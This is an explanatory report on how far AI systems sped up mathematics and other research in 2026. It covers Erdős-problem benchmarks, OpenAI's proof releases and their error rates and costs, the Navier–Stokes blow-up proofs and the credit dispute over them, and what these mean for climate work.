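# Can AI speed up scientific research and climate work? The evidence from mathematics and other fields

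## What counts as speeding up research

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) systems expect them to speed up science, including work on climate change, and much of the support for that expectation comes from mathematical results in 2026. That year, AI systems settled some of the best-known open problems in mathematics, which are precisely stated, published questions that nobody has yet answered. The most famous was the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026) recounts that on 20 November the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he had proved the hypothesis with the assistance of Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic. A week later, VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) extended the point to science in general, while acknowledging that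 people still set the agenda and have to interpret the results.

Some forecasts include numbers. OpenAI, which makes the GPT models, writes in *Advancing the next era of national science* (2026) that AI can help compress decades of scientific progress into years. *OpenAI exec envisions 25 years of science in 5* (Buntz, 2026) reports that Kevin Weil, the company's vice-president for science, has talked of doing the next 25 years of science in five. The Genesis Mission, a US Department of Energy programme that OpenAI supports, aims to double the productivity and impact of American research within a decade. Demis Hassabis, a founder of Google DeepMind, told Fortune (2026) to expect a "golden era of discovery" in 10 to 15 years, with new materials for fusion or solar power. A fivefold gain in five years and a doubling in ten are very different forecasts, and they are hard to compare without knowing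 what would count as progress in each.

Many doubters accept that AI can advance mathematics but question whether it will do the same in other fields. In *What The AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis Means for Science* (2026), the pseudonymous neuroscientist Neuroskeptic expects physics to gain quickly but points out that a shortage of proofs almost never holds biology back. In *Could AI Fix Climate Change?* (Jacobin, 2026), Noah Gordon allows that AI may bring astonishing inventions before mid-century but doubts that politics will change fast enough to use them.

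### The steps of research

Research is a series of steps. Someone chooses a question, reads what others have found, forms an idea, tests it, checks the test and explains the result. Eventually somebody puts the result to use. A chemist might ask whether a battery can work without cobalt, read about the alternatives, guess at a compound, make it and measure it. Another laboratory repeats the measurement, the chemist publishes, and years later a manufacturer builds a factory. A failed test often sends people back to the idea or even to the question.

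AI systems now work on many of these steps. Jedlička (2026), in *Quo Vadis?*, says they take on activities including literature analysis, hypothesis generation, experiment design and critique, and argues that the scientist's part can shrink to setting the objective, prompting the system and supervising it. OpenAI leaves more to people, saying researchers should define the questions, choose the methods, challenge the outputs and validate the results. In the Simons Foundation's *Leaders Explore How AI Is Transforming Scientific Discovery* (2026), Steven Brunton of the University of Washington insists that engineers should still do their own analysis and not simply trust the numbers an AI gives them.

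Explaining a result is an easy step to overlook, because it used to take little extra work after the discovery. A mathematician who had spent years on a proof could usually say why it worked. With AI, mathematicians may have a proof long before they understand it. McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, quotes the mathematician Terence Tao, who wants the profession to put less weight on generating proofs and more on "proof digestion", meaning exposition, refereeing, publication and the search for the right proof of a result to replace its first one.

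How long each step takes depends heavily on the field. In mathematics, a computer can test an idea at once, and the main constraint is computing time. Biology is slower. Amodei, the head of Anthropic, notes in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* that growing cells can take days or weeks, animal experiments months, and experiments on people years. Many of these have to run in sequence because each depends on the one before. Sometimes the data do not exist. Particle physicists, for example, have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them. A step that stays slow in this way is called a bottleneck because it limits the speed of the whole project. Amodei is optimistic about AI but still thinks some projects have a minimum duration that no amount of intelligence can reduce.

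The same difference also affects how good the AI becomes. Columbia Climate School's *Event Recap* (2026) reports that Stephan Hoyer, a computational scientist at the company Periodic Labs, told a meeting in New York that by far the most valuable training data come from tasks with answers a machine can verify, such as whether a program passes its tests or a piece of mathematics is formally correct. Progress has been weaker where the measure of success is vague, and Hoyer finds it hard to imagine training a model to carry out a research agenda over several years. If that is right, AI was always likely to succeed early in mathematics, and its success there is weaker evidence about other fields than it seems.

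### Four meanings of acceleration

The claim that AI speeds up research can mean that a task takes less time, that each researcher produces more, that important results arrive more often, or that benefits reach the public sooner. Evidence for one of these is often poor evidence for another.

The easiest kind of speedup to show is a task that takes less time. Hoyer wanted to add a feature to an atmospheric model, a program that computes how air moves. He guessed that a doctoral student on an internship might need three months and might not succeed. Claude did it in a couple of hours with very little supervision. The gain is clearly large, although the three months are an estimate and no student did the job for comparison. On Brookhaven National Laboratory's site, Google says it thinks AI could also shorten a different step, forming hypotheses, "from years to days".

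Output per researcher means the number of papers, programs, analyses or proofs divided by the number of people who made them. Figures on AI use show that scientists have adopted the technology, but not whether they get more done with it. OpenAI's *AI as a Scientific Collaborator* (2026) reports that roughly 1.3 million people a week use ChatGPT for advanced science and mathematics, and Jedlička cites a Stanford count of about 80,000 AI-related publications in the natural sciences in 2025, up by more than a quarter in a year. Output can also rise while its value falls, and one worry at the Columbia meeting was that good research might get lost in a flood of automated work.

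Counting important results avoids that problem but requires judging which results are important. Amodei tries this for biology. He estimates that about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique such as the gene-editing method CRISPR, drives more than half of the field's progress. He thinks the rate could rise tenfold or more with many more talented researchers, human or artificial, partly because some discoveries could have been made much sooner. Biologists knew from the 1980s that bacteria carry the CRISPR system, but took another 25 years to see that it could edit genes in general. Amodei attributes most of that delay to nobody having the idea, rather than to waiting on an experiment.

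Benefits are harder to trace because they can come long after the research and far from it. At the Columbia meeting, Sarika de Bruyn, who manages data and computing at the university's climate AI centre, described a small example. A resident had used the centre's AI tool to show that a neighbourhood was at risk from heat waves, and so won sprinkler caps for its fire hydrants. Mathematics has few such examples so far. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) knows of no direct practical implications of the hundreds of AI-written papers that OpenAI released that October. Aaronson is also impatient with people who harp on this, and expects some of the ideas to prove useful once mathematicians understand them.

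Hoyer's coding work shows that a task can speed up without anyone benefiting noticeably sooner. Claude finished the code within hours. Before a farmer or a flood planner benefits, someone has to test the altered model against past weather to see whether its forecasts improve, persuade a forecasting centre to adopt it, and get the better forecasts to people who can act on them. Faster coding shortens none of these steps, and if they take years, saving three months makes little difference. So it makes sense to use "acceleration" only for a rise in the rate at which research produces results, and to say that a task got faster when that is all the evidence supports.

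### Models, agents and degrees of contribution

Computers have helped with discovery for decades. Jedlička gives the early example of BACON, a program from the 1970s and 1980s that used rules people had written out in full to search for simple numerical laws linking two variables. Today's systems learn from data instead, and they come in two broad types.

A task-specific model does one scientific job, and can be very good at it but useless for anything else. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is the standard example, and AI models that forecast the weather are also task-specific. A general-purpose model, such as GPT, Claude or Gemini, learns from a broad body of text and code, and people can use it for many tasks, from summarising papers to writing a proof.

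An agent is a general-purpose model that plans and takes many steps by itself, using tools such as code and search. At the Columbia meeting, Ignacio Lopez Gomez of Google Research compared a task-specific weather model to a very good hammer and an agent to a blacksmith who knows how to use all the tools in the shop. Agents can also work in teams. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes about 10,000 agents that exchanged messages, ran code and reached a proof about fluid motion some 88 hours after the first ones started. Some agents direct laboratory robots to carry out physical experiments. The boundary between agents and ordinary chat assistants is blurred, and Jedlička treats the two as points on a scale of autonomy.

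The mathematical proofs of 2026 came from general-purpose models, mostly working as agents, whereas AlphaFold's success came from years of specialised design for a single problem. Success with one type of system is weak evidence of how well the other would do in the same field.

Results can also be classified by how much the AI contributed, whatever type of system it was. A result is AI-assisted if people led the work and the AI gave useful help, for instance by writing a search program or checking a proof. It is AI co-developed if people led but the AI supplied some essential steps, such as a key lemma (a smaller result used to prove the main one). It is AI-discovered if the AI produced the central idea, whether an argument, a construction or a counterexample, and people then verified it and wrote it up. A result gets none of these labels if the AI only proofread the paper or drew figures.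 The labels describe who supplied the ideas, not how hard or important the problem was, and outsiders cannot always apply them with confidence. Neuroskeptic finds it unclear how to divide the credit for the Riemann proof between Claude and Alpöge, partly because Anthropic has not published the full logs.

### What a proof is, and what Lean checks

A mathematical proof is a series of statements ending with the theorem, in which each statement follows logically from definitions, basic assumptions or statements already proved. For example, we can prove that the sum of two even numbers is even. An even number is twice a whole number, so we can write the two numbers as 2*a* and 2*b*, where *a* and *b* are whole numbers. Their sum is 2*a* + 2*b* = 2(*a* + *b*), which is also twice a whole number. This proof covers every pair of even numbers, which testing examples could not do.

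Lean is a programming language in which people or AI systems can write a proof so that a computer checks every step and rejects the proof if any step does not follow. This is very useful to an AI, which can try thousands of approaches, discard the failures and build on the lemmas that pass. However, Lean does not check whether the formal statement matches the question people meant to ask. If someone mistakenly defined "even" as "a multiple of four", Lean would accept a correct proof about multiples of four, but the claim about even numbers would remain unproved. Somebody therefore has to read the definitions and the final statement, which is far less work than reading the whole proof. The empirical sciences have no equivalent of Lean because, as Neuroskeptic stresses, they depend on data, and nobody can have perfect confidence in data.

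### Climate work and public goods

Climate work has three parts, and AI could help with one without helping with the others. The first is understanding the climate by measuring and modelling it. The second is mitigation, which means cutting the emissions that warm the climate and usually also includes removing carbon dioxide from the air. The third is adaptation, which means coping with warming through measures such as flood defences, heat warnings and hardier crops.

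Mathematics and coding agents are most relevant to climate research where the goal is understanding. Pierre Gentine, who directs Columbia's climate AI centre, described agents that convert decades-old climate code from Fortran into Python, which runs on modern chips and can be read by more people. The link can also be weaker than it seems. Climate models use the Navier–Stokes equations, but the proof that OpenAI's agents found concerns speeds that grow without limit in an idealised fluid. Smithsonian Magazine explains that this cannot happen in a real fluid.

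Technology leaders talk mostly about mitigation. Gordon's article describes some of their hopes. Hassabis wonders about a "perfect battery", and Amodei mentions carbon removal, clean energy and laboratory-grown meat. On adaptation, Lopez Gomez reported that an agent-based system, after one to two months of development, had produced forecasts for California that were better than the state's operational ones. Better forecasts may save lives in a hotter climate, but they do not by themselves cut emissions.

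Much of this work also yields public goods, which many people can use at once and which are hard to charge for. Theorems, storm warnings and a stable climate are all examples. A company that invents a better battery can sell it and withhold it from anyone who does not pay. But removing a tonne of carbon dioxide from the air benefits everyone on Earth, whether or not they pay, so a company that does this has no obvious customer unless a government or a donor steps in. Gordon criticises climate scenarios in which carbon removal grows a thousandfold within two or three decades, because deploying it earns nobody any money.

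## AI attempts on lists of open problems in mathematics

When a company announces that its model has solved a famous problem, outsiders don't learn how often the model fails. A list of problems drawn up in advance helps, because every problem the model leaves unsolved counts as a failure. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) takes up Terence Tao's complaint that companies announce successes and not failures. Tao also objects that outsiders seldom learn how many attempts a result took, what they cost, how much mathematicians guided the model, or how much of the solution had already been published.

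### The Erdős problems

The list that AI developers use most comes from Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996. Erdős posed thousands of questions, mainly in number theory and combinatorics (the mathematics of counting and arrangement), and offered cash prizes for many of them. They were scattered across more than 1,000 papers until 2023, when Thomas Bloom, now at the University of Manchester, began collecting them on a website. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*, Bloom hoped that modern methods would resolve the obscure ones and leave a core of hard, interesting problems. The site listed 565 solved problems and 652 open ones when the article appeared.

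"Open" on the site means that Bloom does not know of a solution, though someone may have published one. In October 2025 Mehtaab Sawhney, a mathematician at Columbia University, asked ChatGPT about problem 339 because it looked too easy to be open. ChatGPT found a paper that contained a solution. Sawhney and Mark Sellke of OpenAI then used the same method to find solutions to nine more problems and partial solutions to another 11 in other people's papers, according to Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?* Some OpenAI researchers promoted GPT-5's work as a mathematical breakthrough and met a backlash, according to eWeek's *OpenAI's Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem*.

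Finding these existing solutions was still useful, because a mathematician who does not know that a problem is solved may waste months on it. An ordinary search can miss the solution, since the paper containing it may never mention Erdős. Google's Gemini, for instance, found a passing remark in a 1981 paper that settled problem 1089, though the paper's author had not realised it. AI also sped up the sorting of the list. In the roughly four months to February 2026, AI tools helped to move about 100 problems into the solved column, mostly by finding existing solutions. Bloom's site had recorded only 111 such changes from all causes in the 20 months before September 2025.

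### From forgotten papers to new proofs

New proofs followed within months, many of them from amateurs and students. In December 2025 Kevin Barreto, an undergraduate at Cambridge, and Liam Price, who had dropped out of university, began giving batches of Erdős problems to GPT-5.2. They found that it did badly when told a problem was unsolved, so they worded their prompts to make the problems sound easier. Price would then paste a proposed proof into a new conversation, ask the model to look for faults, and repeat this until the proof seemed to hold.

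On Christmas morning Barreto posted a proof for problem 333 as the first that an AI had solved by itself. Within hours another user pointed out that Erdős had settled it in 1977. The pair had more success on 4 January 2026 with problem 728, which concerns when certain numbers divide others. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) reports that the question on the website was vague and that the first proof answered only one reading of it. GPT-5.2 Pro then extended the argument, and Aristotle, an AI system from the company Harmonic, turned it into a formal proof. Nobody has found an earlier solution. Liu (2026), in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, still considers the problem minor and within reach of known methods.

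In January 2026 a team led by Google DeepMind ran Gemini on 700 problems marked open on the list, and reported four new solutions and nine forgotten ones from the literature. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) cautions against treating 13 out of 700 as a success rate for proofs, since it includes the solutions found in the literature. The four new solutions amount to 0.6% of the problems.

A second DeepMind team, in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (2026), used agents that write proofs in Lean. The best agent resolved 9 of 353 formal statements of open Erdős problems, or 2.5%, for a few hundred dollars per problem. One Erdős problem can yield several formal statements, and Adamczewski and Bloom trace the nine back to seven problems. Four of these are clearly resolved, whether a fifth is resolved depends on how one reads "density", and the other two remain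 open because the agent settled only parts or variants of them.

The same agent proved 44 of 492 conjectures from an online encyclopedia of integer sequences. *OEIS Open* (2026) reports that a simpler agent later resolved 147 of the same 492, or 30%, with a budget of $50 per conjecture. On a random sample of them, the best models resolved 43–44% with $200 per conjecture. The conjectures did not change, so the rise must come from better models, better agents and more money. Adamczewski and Bloom consider the significance of these conjectures uncertain, and the results do not show that AI can solve 44% of the problems mathematicians care about.

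### The unit distance conjecture

The first AI proof to widely impress mathematicians answered a question Erdős asked in 1946 about how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Points spaced one unit apart along a line give *n* − 1 such pairs, and a square grid gives about 2*n*. A suitably rescaled grid gives slightly more, *n* to the power 1 + *C*/log log *n*, where *C* is a constant. The term *C*/log log *n* shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, but extremely slowly.

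Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do substantially better, meaning that the number of pairs is always at most *n* to the power 1 + o(1), where o(1) tends to zero as *n* grows.

On 20 May 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had disproved the conjecture. For infinitely many values of *n*, the proof constructs arrangements with at least *n* to the power 1 + *δ* pairs, where *δ* is a fixed positive number. Because *δ* does not shrink as *n* grows, the conjecture is false. The model gave no value for *δ*, but Will Sawin of Princeton University showed that 0.014 works.

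The result disproves mathematicians' decades-old belief that the grid was essentially the best arrangement. The improvement is numerically tiny, because at that exponent the number of pairs per point doubles only when the number of points grows by a factor of about 3 × 10²¹. The true growth rate remains unknown, since the best upper limit, from 1984, has an exponent of 4/3.

The idea behind the proof came from algebraic number theory, a field distant from the problem. Erdős's grid can be described with the Gaussian integers, which are numbers of the form *a* + *bi*, where *a* and *b* are whole numbers and *i* is the square root of −1. The model replaced them with more complicated number systems whose extra symmetries create many more differences of length one. Specialists already knew how to show that such systems exist, but nobody had successfully applied them to this problem.

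By the definitions used earlier, the result is AI-discovered. OpenAI was testing a general-purpose model on a collection of Erdős problems, and the model produced the central idea. Nine mathematicians then explained the proof, simplified it and discussed its importance. One of them, the Fields medallist Tim Gowers, said he would have recommended it to the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's leading journals, "without any hesitation". Bloom's answer on whether it had taught mathematicians something new was "a moderated yes". He and three others soon used related techniques to disprove another Erdős conjecture, about sums and products of real numbers, so the proof did help further research. It is weak evidence of how often AI makes such discoveries, however, because OpenAI did not say in its announcement how many other problems were in the collection.

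### Ten results in August 2026

OpenAI's next release, *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, had the same gap. Published on 1 August, it presents results by an internal version of Astra, a model the company had not yet released. The results include tighter limits on how densely spheres can pack in high dimensions, a lower bound on the work needed for certain calculations, and solutions to three Erdős problems. The model generated the arguments, people used it to prepare the manuscripts, and it then wrote a Lean certificate (a formal proof that Lean accepts) for each result.

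OpenAI put the cost of finding the ten solutions at roughly $2,000. This covers the tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes), priced at the rates for OpenAI's Sol model. It doesn't include the cost of failed attempts. Noam Brown of OpenAI acknowledged that the company had tried other major problems without success, and eWeek's *OpenAI's New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* called the number of attempts "the missing number".

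The pseudonymous Mastodon user theHigherGeometer (2026) passed on a rumour from San Francisco that OpenAI had tried about 500 problems, which would make the success rate about 2%. If each attempt cost as much as the average success, $200, the total would have been around $100,000. This estimate rests on hearsay, but it shows that the $2,000 is a poor guide to the cost of finding a new theorem.

Knowing which problems models can solve also mattered. Soon after the release, Levent Alpöge gave the same ten problems to Claude Fable, an Anthropic model already in use, and had solutions to five within a day. He used a generic prompt and gave the model no internet access. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, concludes that existing models could prove some major results if someone asked them the right question. Better models may have helped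 too. Henry Yuen, whose 2016 theorem was the starting point for one of the ten proofs, had tried GPT-5.5 on that problem a month earlier and made little progress.

Some specialists objected to how OpenAI described the work. The company first wrote that no one had made progress on the main result of these problems for at least a decade. In Scientific American's *OpenAI's latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*, Stephen Miller of Yeshiva University complains that the sphere-packing proof presents an argument he and a collaborator published in 2016 as its own. Francesco Fournier-Facio of Cambridge found that a key step in another proof combined ideas from papers of 2016 and 2019. That proof answered a central open question in group theory by showing that some groups cannot be closely approximated by simpler ones. OpenAI has since changed its wording and promised small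 updates to the paper. The complaints suggest that the proofs add less to earlier work than they first appeared to, though they don't make the theorems false.

### The release of 6 October 2026

OpenAI's next release was far larger and included a count of attempts. OpenAI had given about 4,000 problems to an unreleased model, and on 6 October posted 722 manuscripts on 372 of them. Many results take up several manuscripts. The problems come from most broad areas of mathematics and from theoretical computer science. The best-known result limits where the zeros of the zeta function can lie, a step towards the Riemann hypothesis.

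Most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent, according to *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026). By contrast, 10,000 agents had worked on the Navier–Stokes problem a few weeks before. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average computing effort per result at about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, the company's most expensive consumer service. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) very roughly estimates the cost of this at $100 to $1,000. If the failed attempts cost the same, the 4,000 attempts would have cost between $400,000 and $4 million in total. That is about $1,100 to $11,000 for each problem with a result, which would still be cheap compared with a mathematician's salary.

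In Leech and colleagues' breakdown of the 372 problems, OpenAI claims full solutions for 63% (about 234) and solutions to special cases for another 27%. Counterexamples, which can sometimes be found by searching through many candidates, make up only 21% (78 problems). Most of the results are proofs of general statements.

About 42% of the problems, or 156, came with a complete Lean certificate. Lean cannot check whether the formal statements match the original questions, and as of 10 October nobody had confirmed that they did. Readers had to check the remaining solutions themselves. *OpenAI Math Collection* (Fortnow, 2026) quotes a warning from OpenAI's notes that "some of the unformalized results could have issues".

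Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew the three on 7 October because of a sign error. The error invalidated the argument in one paper and a construction that the other two relied on. Within days OpenAI had also revised 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level.

Errors can spread in this way because many of the papers build on one another. One manuscript, for example, concludes that no algorithm can always tell whether an equation such as *y*² = *x*³ − 2 has a solution in fractions. Mathematicians have known since 1970 that no algorithm can do this for whole-number solutions, but the question for fractions had stayed open. The 62-page proof relies on results from two other papers in the same release, and nobody had confirmed either result by 10 October.

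More mistakes have emerged since. Liu describes OSVerify, a system in which one AI agent proposes errors in a proof and another tests whether they are real. It found mistakes in each of the 11 OpenAI preprints it examined, although Liu helped to build it, so this is not a neutral test. The theorems may still be true, since authors can often repair a faulty proof, but the results suggest that the manuscripts without Lean certificates need careful reading before anyone builds on them.

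The totals have changed little since the first week. Liu's notes from November still list 722 manuscripts on 372 problems, with three withdrawn and 14 revised. The share of manuscripts with Lean certificates may well have risen, because OpenAI promised to add more certificates as it obtained them.

Mathematicians who work on these problems generally did not dismiss them as easy. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Xiaolei Wu writes that the group theory section contained almost all the major open problems in the field. Henry Wilton cares about more than a dozen problems on the list but expects checking and digesting the proofs to take months. He also complains that OpenAI did not share how it selected the problems, which makes the success rate hard to interpret.

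### What the success rates mean

The simplest calculation, 372 divided by 4,000, gives 9.3%. Counting only the 63% that OpenAI calls fully solved lowers the rate to about 5.9%. Counting only the problems that had a complete Lean certificate in the first week gives 3.9%. The last figure is the safest but probably too low, because a correct proof may not have been formalised yet.

All three rates depend on which problems OpenAI chose. As an invented example, suppose that 400 of the 4,000 problems were relatively easy, and that the model got results on 30% of those and 7% of the other 3,600. That gives 120 + 252 = 372 results, as in the real release. The same model would have had a rate of 7% without the easier problems and 11.2% with twice as many of them. The results so far show that lists of open problems do differ greatly in difficulty.

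| Test | Problems tried | Resolved | Rate | Spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, January 2026 | 700 Erdős problems marked open | 4 new solutions | 0.6% | Not stated |
| Google DeepMind, May 2026 | 353 formal statements of Erdős problems | 9 | 2.5% | A few hundred dollars per problem |
| *OEIS Open*, August 2026 | 492 conjectures about integer sequences | 147 | 30% | $50 per problem |
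| *FrontierMath Erdős*, September 2026 | 68 conjectures chosen for interest and difficulty | 2 | 3% | $300 per problem |
| OpenAI, October 2026 | About 4,000 problems | 372, of which about 234 in full | 9.3%, or 5.9% in full | About three hours of ChatGPT Pro per result |

Success rates are even higher on problems that somebody has already solved. In First Proof, a test that began in February 2026, eleven mathematicians set ten problems from their own research whose proofs they had not yet published. An OpenAI model solved about five, and a DeepMind agent solved six. In a second round, seven of ten new problems received a passing answer from at least one of four AI systems. The organisers knew that every problem had a fairly short proof, which nobody can know about an open problem.

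The research group Epoch AI built a list of open problems partly to provide the missing count of failures. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* describes the list, FrontierMath: Open Problems, for which mathematicians help rate how significant a solution would be. It contains about 50 problems whose answers a computer program can check. One asked for a Hadamard matrix of order 668, which is a 668-by-668 table of 1s and −1s in which any two different rows agree in exactly half their places. Such a table is very hard to find but easy to check. Alpöge and two colleagues found one in August 2026 with Claude's help.

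Most open problems require a general proof rather than an object, so they do not fit this format. Epoch AI estimates that 10–40% of its problems are impossible to solve in the required form, so a model may fail on a problem because no such solution exists. The checking programs can also be faulty, and Epoch AI removed two problems in July 2026 for that reason.

*FrontierMath Erdős* avoids these difficulties by requiring a proof or disproof in Lean. Bloom chose 68 conjectures that would each merit a paper in a high-level journal if a person resolved them. Five models each tried every conjecture once, without human help, with limits of $300 and 72 hours per attempt. GPT-6 Astra resolved two, and the other four resolved none. Some attempts may have failed because writing a proof in Lean is difficult, since a model can have the right idea but reach the spending limit before formalising it.

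The test also shows that counting only successful attempts understates the cost of a solution. Astra's two successful attempts cost $218 and $247, but the whole benchmark run cost roughly $20,000, or about $10,000 per solution. Adamczewski and Bloom then made further attempts with Astra, often with larger budgets, which brought the total to five solved conjectures and the overall cost to more than $220,000, or about $44,000 per solution. A total of 172 attempts on 56 of the still-unsolved conjectures produced nothing.

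One of the extra solutions answered a question that Erdős first asked in 1931. It concerns sets of *n* positive whole numbers in which no two different selections add up to the same total. The set {1, 2, 4, 8} qualifies, but {1, 2, 3} does not, because 1 + 2 = 3. Erdős asked whether the largest number in such a set is always at least some fixed fraction of 2 to the power *n*. If the set consists of the first *n* powers of two, starting from 1, the fraction is half, and earlier mathematicians had found sets that lowered it to about 22%. Astra proved that the fraction can be made as small as one likes, so the answer is no. It succeeded in two of four attempts, at costs of $405 and $1,384, so the solution does not count towards its official score.

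Another of the 68 conjectures concerns how many colours are needed to paint the plane so that no two points one unit apart have the same colour. Mathematicians knew that the answer was five, six or seven, and Astra failed to prove or disprove that it was five. OpenAI's October release includes a manuscript with a claimed proof that five colours are not enough. If the proof is right, a newer model settled the conjecture within weeks of Astra's test.

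## The Navier–Stokes proofs and the dispute over credit

In September 2026, OpenAI set roughly 10,000 agents to work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about how fluids move. It is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, for each of which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million in 2000. The agents answered the question, but their proof started a dispute over credit, partly because two mathematicians had been using OpenAI's tools on a closely related problem.

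### What the equations describe

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law (force equals mass times acceleration) to a fluid such as water or air. They treat the fluid as continuous and ignore its molecules. For a fluid whose density is constant and set to 1, they are:

∂**u**/∂*t* + (**u** · ∇)**u** = −∇*p* + *ν*∇²**u** + **f**  and  ∇ · **u** = 0

Here **u** is the velocity of the fluid at each point and time. The left side of the first equation is the acceleration of a small parcel of fluid. The right side adds up the forces on the parcel from differences in the pressure *p*, from viscosity (friction within the fluid, with strength *ν*) and from any outside force **f**, such as gravity or a propeller. The second equation means that fluid cannot pile up or thin out anywhere. Without viscosity, these become the simpler Euler equations.

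A "blow-up", or singularity, occurs if the speed of an initially smooth flow grows without limit in a finite time. A simpler equation shows how this can happen. If a quantity *x* starts at 1 and grows at a rate equal to *x*, it becomes huge but stays finite. If it grows at a rate equal to *x*² instead, then *x* = 1/(1 − *t*), which is 10 at time 0.9, 100 at time 0.99 and infinite at time 1. The term (**u** · ∇)**u** also contains the velocity twice, so fast motion can make the fluid move even faster, while viscosity tends to smooth the motion out. For about 90 years, nobody knew whether viscosity always prevents a blow-up.

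The official problem can be solved by proving any one of four statements. Under statements A and B, a fluid with no outside force always stays smooth, either in endless space (A) or in space that repeats like wallpaper (B). Under statements C and D, a fluid can break down, or "blow up", in those same two settings, and a smooth outside force, meaning one without jumps or kinks, may act on it. An unforced blow-up is the stronger result because it disproves A or B and also proves C or D, since zero counts as a smooth force. A forced blow-up leaves A and B open.

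The problem remains difficult even when a force is allowed, because the force must be smooth. Anyone can imagine a flow that speeds up without limit and rearrange the equation to find the force that would produce it, but if the speed becomes infinite, the force normally does too. A proof needs a flow in which the enormous terms in the equation cancel so precisely that the remaining force is smooth.

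### The route through an outside force

Two Spanish mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, developed the strategy behind the September results. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* explains that most researchers were using computer simulations to look for blow-ups, whereas Martínez-Zoroa's 2021 doctoral dissertation introduced methods that need no computer. Their method adds infinitely many layers of motion to a flow, each smaller than the last. The larger motions amplify the smaller ones exponentially until the smaller ones take over and the next step can begin (Tao, 2026). By 2023 the pair had proved a blow-up for a version of the Euler equations, but the combined force needed for all the layers was not smooth.

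Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, took up this approach as a personal project about a year before the September announcements. They used AI models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and progress was slow until 15 August 2026, when they obtained a proof that the Euler equations can blow up under a smooth force. They had verified it in Lean by 22 August. Buckmaster called the first AI-written proof Alpöge sent him "the most horrendous I have ever read", and they spent the next two weeks trying to make it readable. They published it late on 7 September, together with similar results for two related systems of equations.

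OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof about 12 hours later. By OpenAI's account, the effort began on 1 September, when staff heard rumours that two Millennium Prize problems had been solved. They set a new internal model to work on all the open ones and some easier problems. Nearly 100 agents took about 50 hours to prove that the Euler equations can blow up without any outside force. Staff then moved agents from the other prize problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler proof. They also used Codex, the company's coding agent, to pass useful ideas between groups.

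The agents' solution is a vortex that spirals inward and stretches into a long, thin shape. Its core shrinks as it speeds up, which keeps the energy finite. Kinetic energy is proportional to the square of speed, so if the speed doubles, the fast region must shrink to a quarter of its volume or less to avoid gaining energy. The proof establishes statements C and D. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write the proof in Lean and verify it.

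OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). The blogger Simon Willison calculated that the 300 billion tokens the agents wrote across all the problems would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. About 130 billion of those tokens were for Navier–Stokes, or $6.5 million at the same price. The internal model's real cost could be quite different, but even a few million dollars is thousands of times the estimated cost of a typical result in the October release.

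OpenAI does not intend to claim the prize. Howlett writes in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* that the proof seems eligible only through a "controversial loophole", its use of an outside force. The official problem explicitly allows such a force, so the proof solves the problem as written. But it left open whether a fluid can blow up without one, which many people understand to be the problem.

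### The unforced results of November

Alpöge and Buckmaster answered that question on 20 November. They made heavy use of AI to prove that the Navier–Stokes equations can blow up with no outside force, and the proof has a Lean version. *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Tao, 2026) explains that the proof follows one of the routes experts had expected to work. A computer first finds an approximate solution that repeats its shape at smaller and smaller scales. The proof then shows that an exact solution lies close to the approximate one.

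The two also worked with Matei Coiculescu on a proof of unforced blow-up for the Euler equations, which also has a Lean version. OpenAI's agents had already proved such a result in September. Tao considers the Euler paper the better digested of the two November fluid results. He calls the Navier–Stokes paper "technically human-readable" but says it still needs work to become a professionally written proof.

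| Announced in 2026 | By | Equations | Outside force |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 September | Alpöge and Buckmaster | Euler | Smooth |
| 8 September | OpenAI | Euler | None |
| 8 September | OpenAI | Navier–Stokes | Smooth |
| 20 November | Alpöge, Buckmaster and Coiculescu | Euler | None |
| 20 November | Alpöge and Buckmaster | Navier–Stokes | None |

### Weather and climate models

These proofs will probably do little for weather or climate models. Days before the first of them appeared, Tao (2026) wrote that neither a blow-up nor a guarantee of smoothness would radically change how people model the weather or climate change. Atmospheric scientists already use computer simulations of fluids extensively and understand well what these can and cannot do. Cook adds in *Navier-Stokes in the news* that people have solved the equations numerically for decades, and that the properties at issue in the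 prize problem are "of little interest in practice".

How weather models work supports the same conclusion, though this is an inference, not a published finding. A weather model divides the air into cells, often kilometres wide, and approximates what happens inside each one. A vortex that shrinks towards a point would soon be too small for the model to represent. Better approximations of clouds and turbulence would help forecasters much more, and neither proof provides those. Kovac writes in *What does OpenAI's fluid-dynamics breakthrough mean for real-world engineering?* that practical uses may be years away, if they ever come.

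### The dispute between Buckmaster and OpenAI

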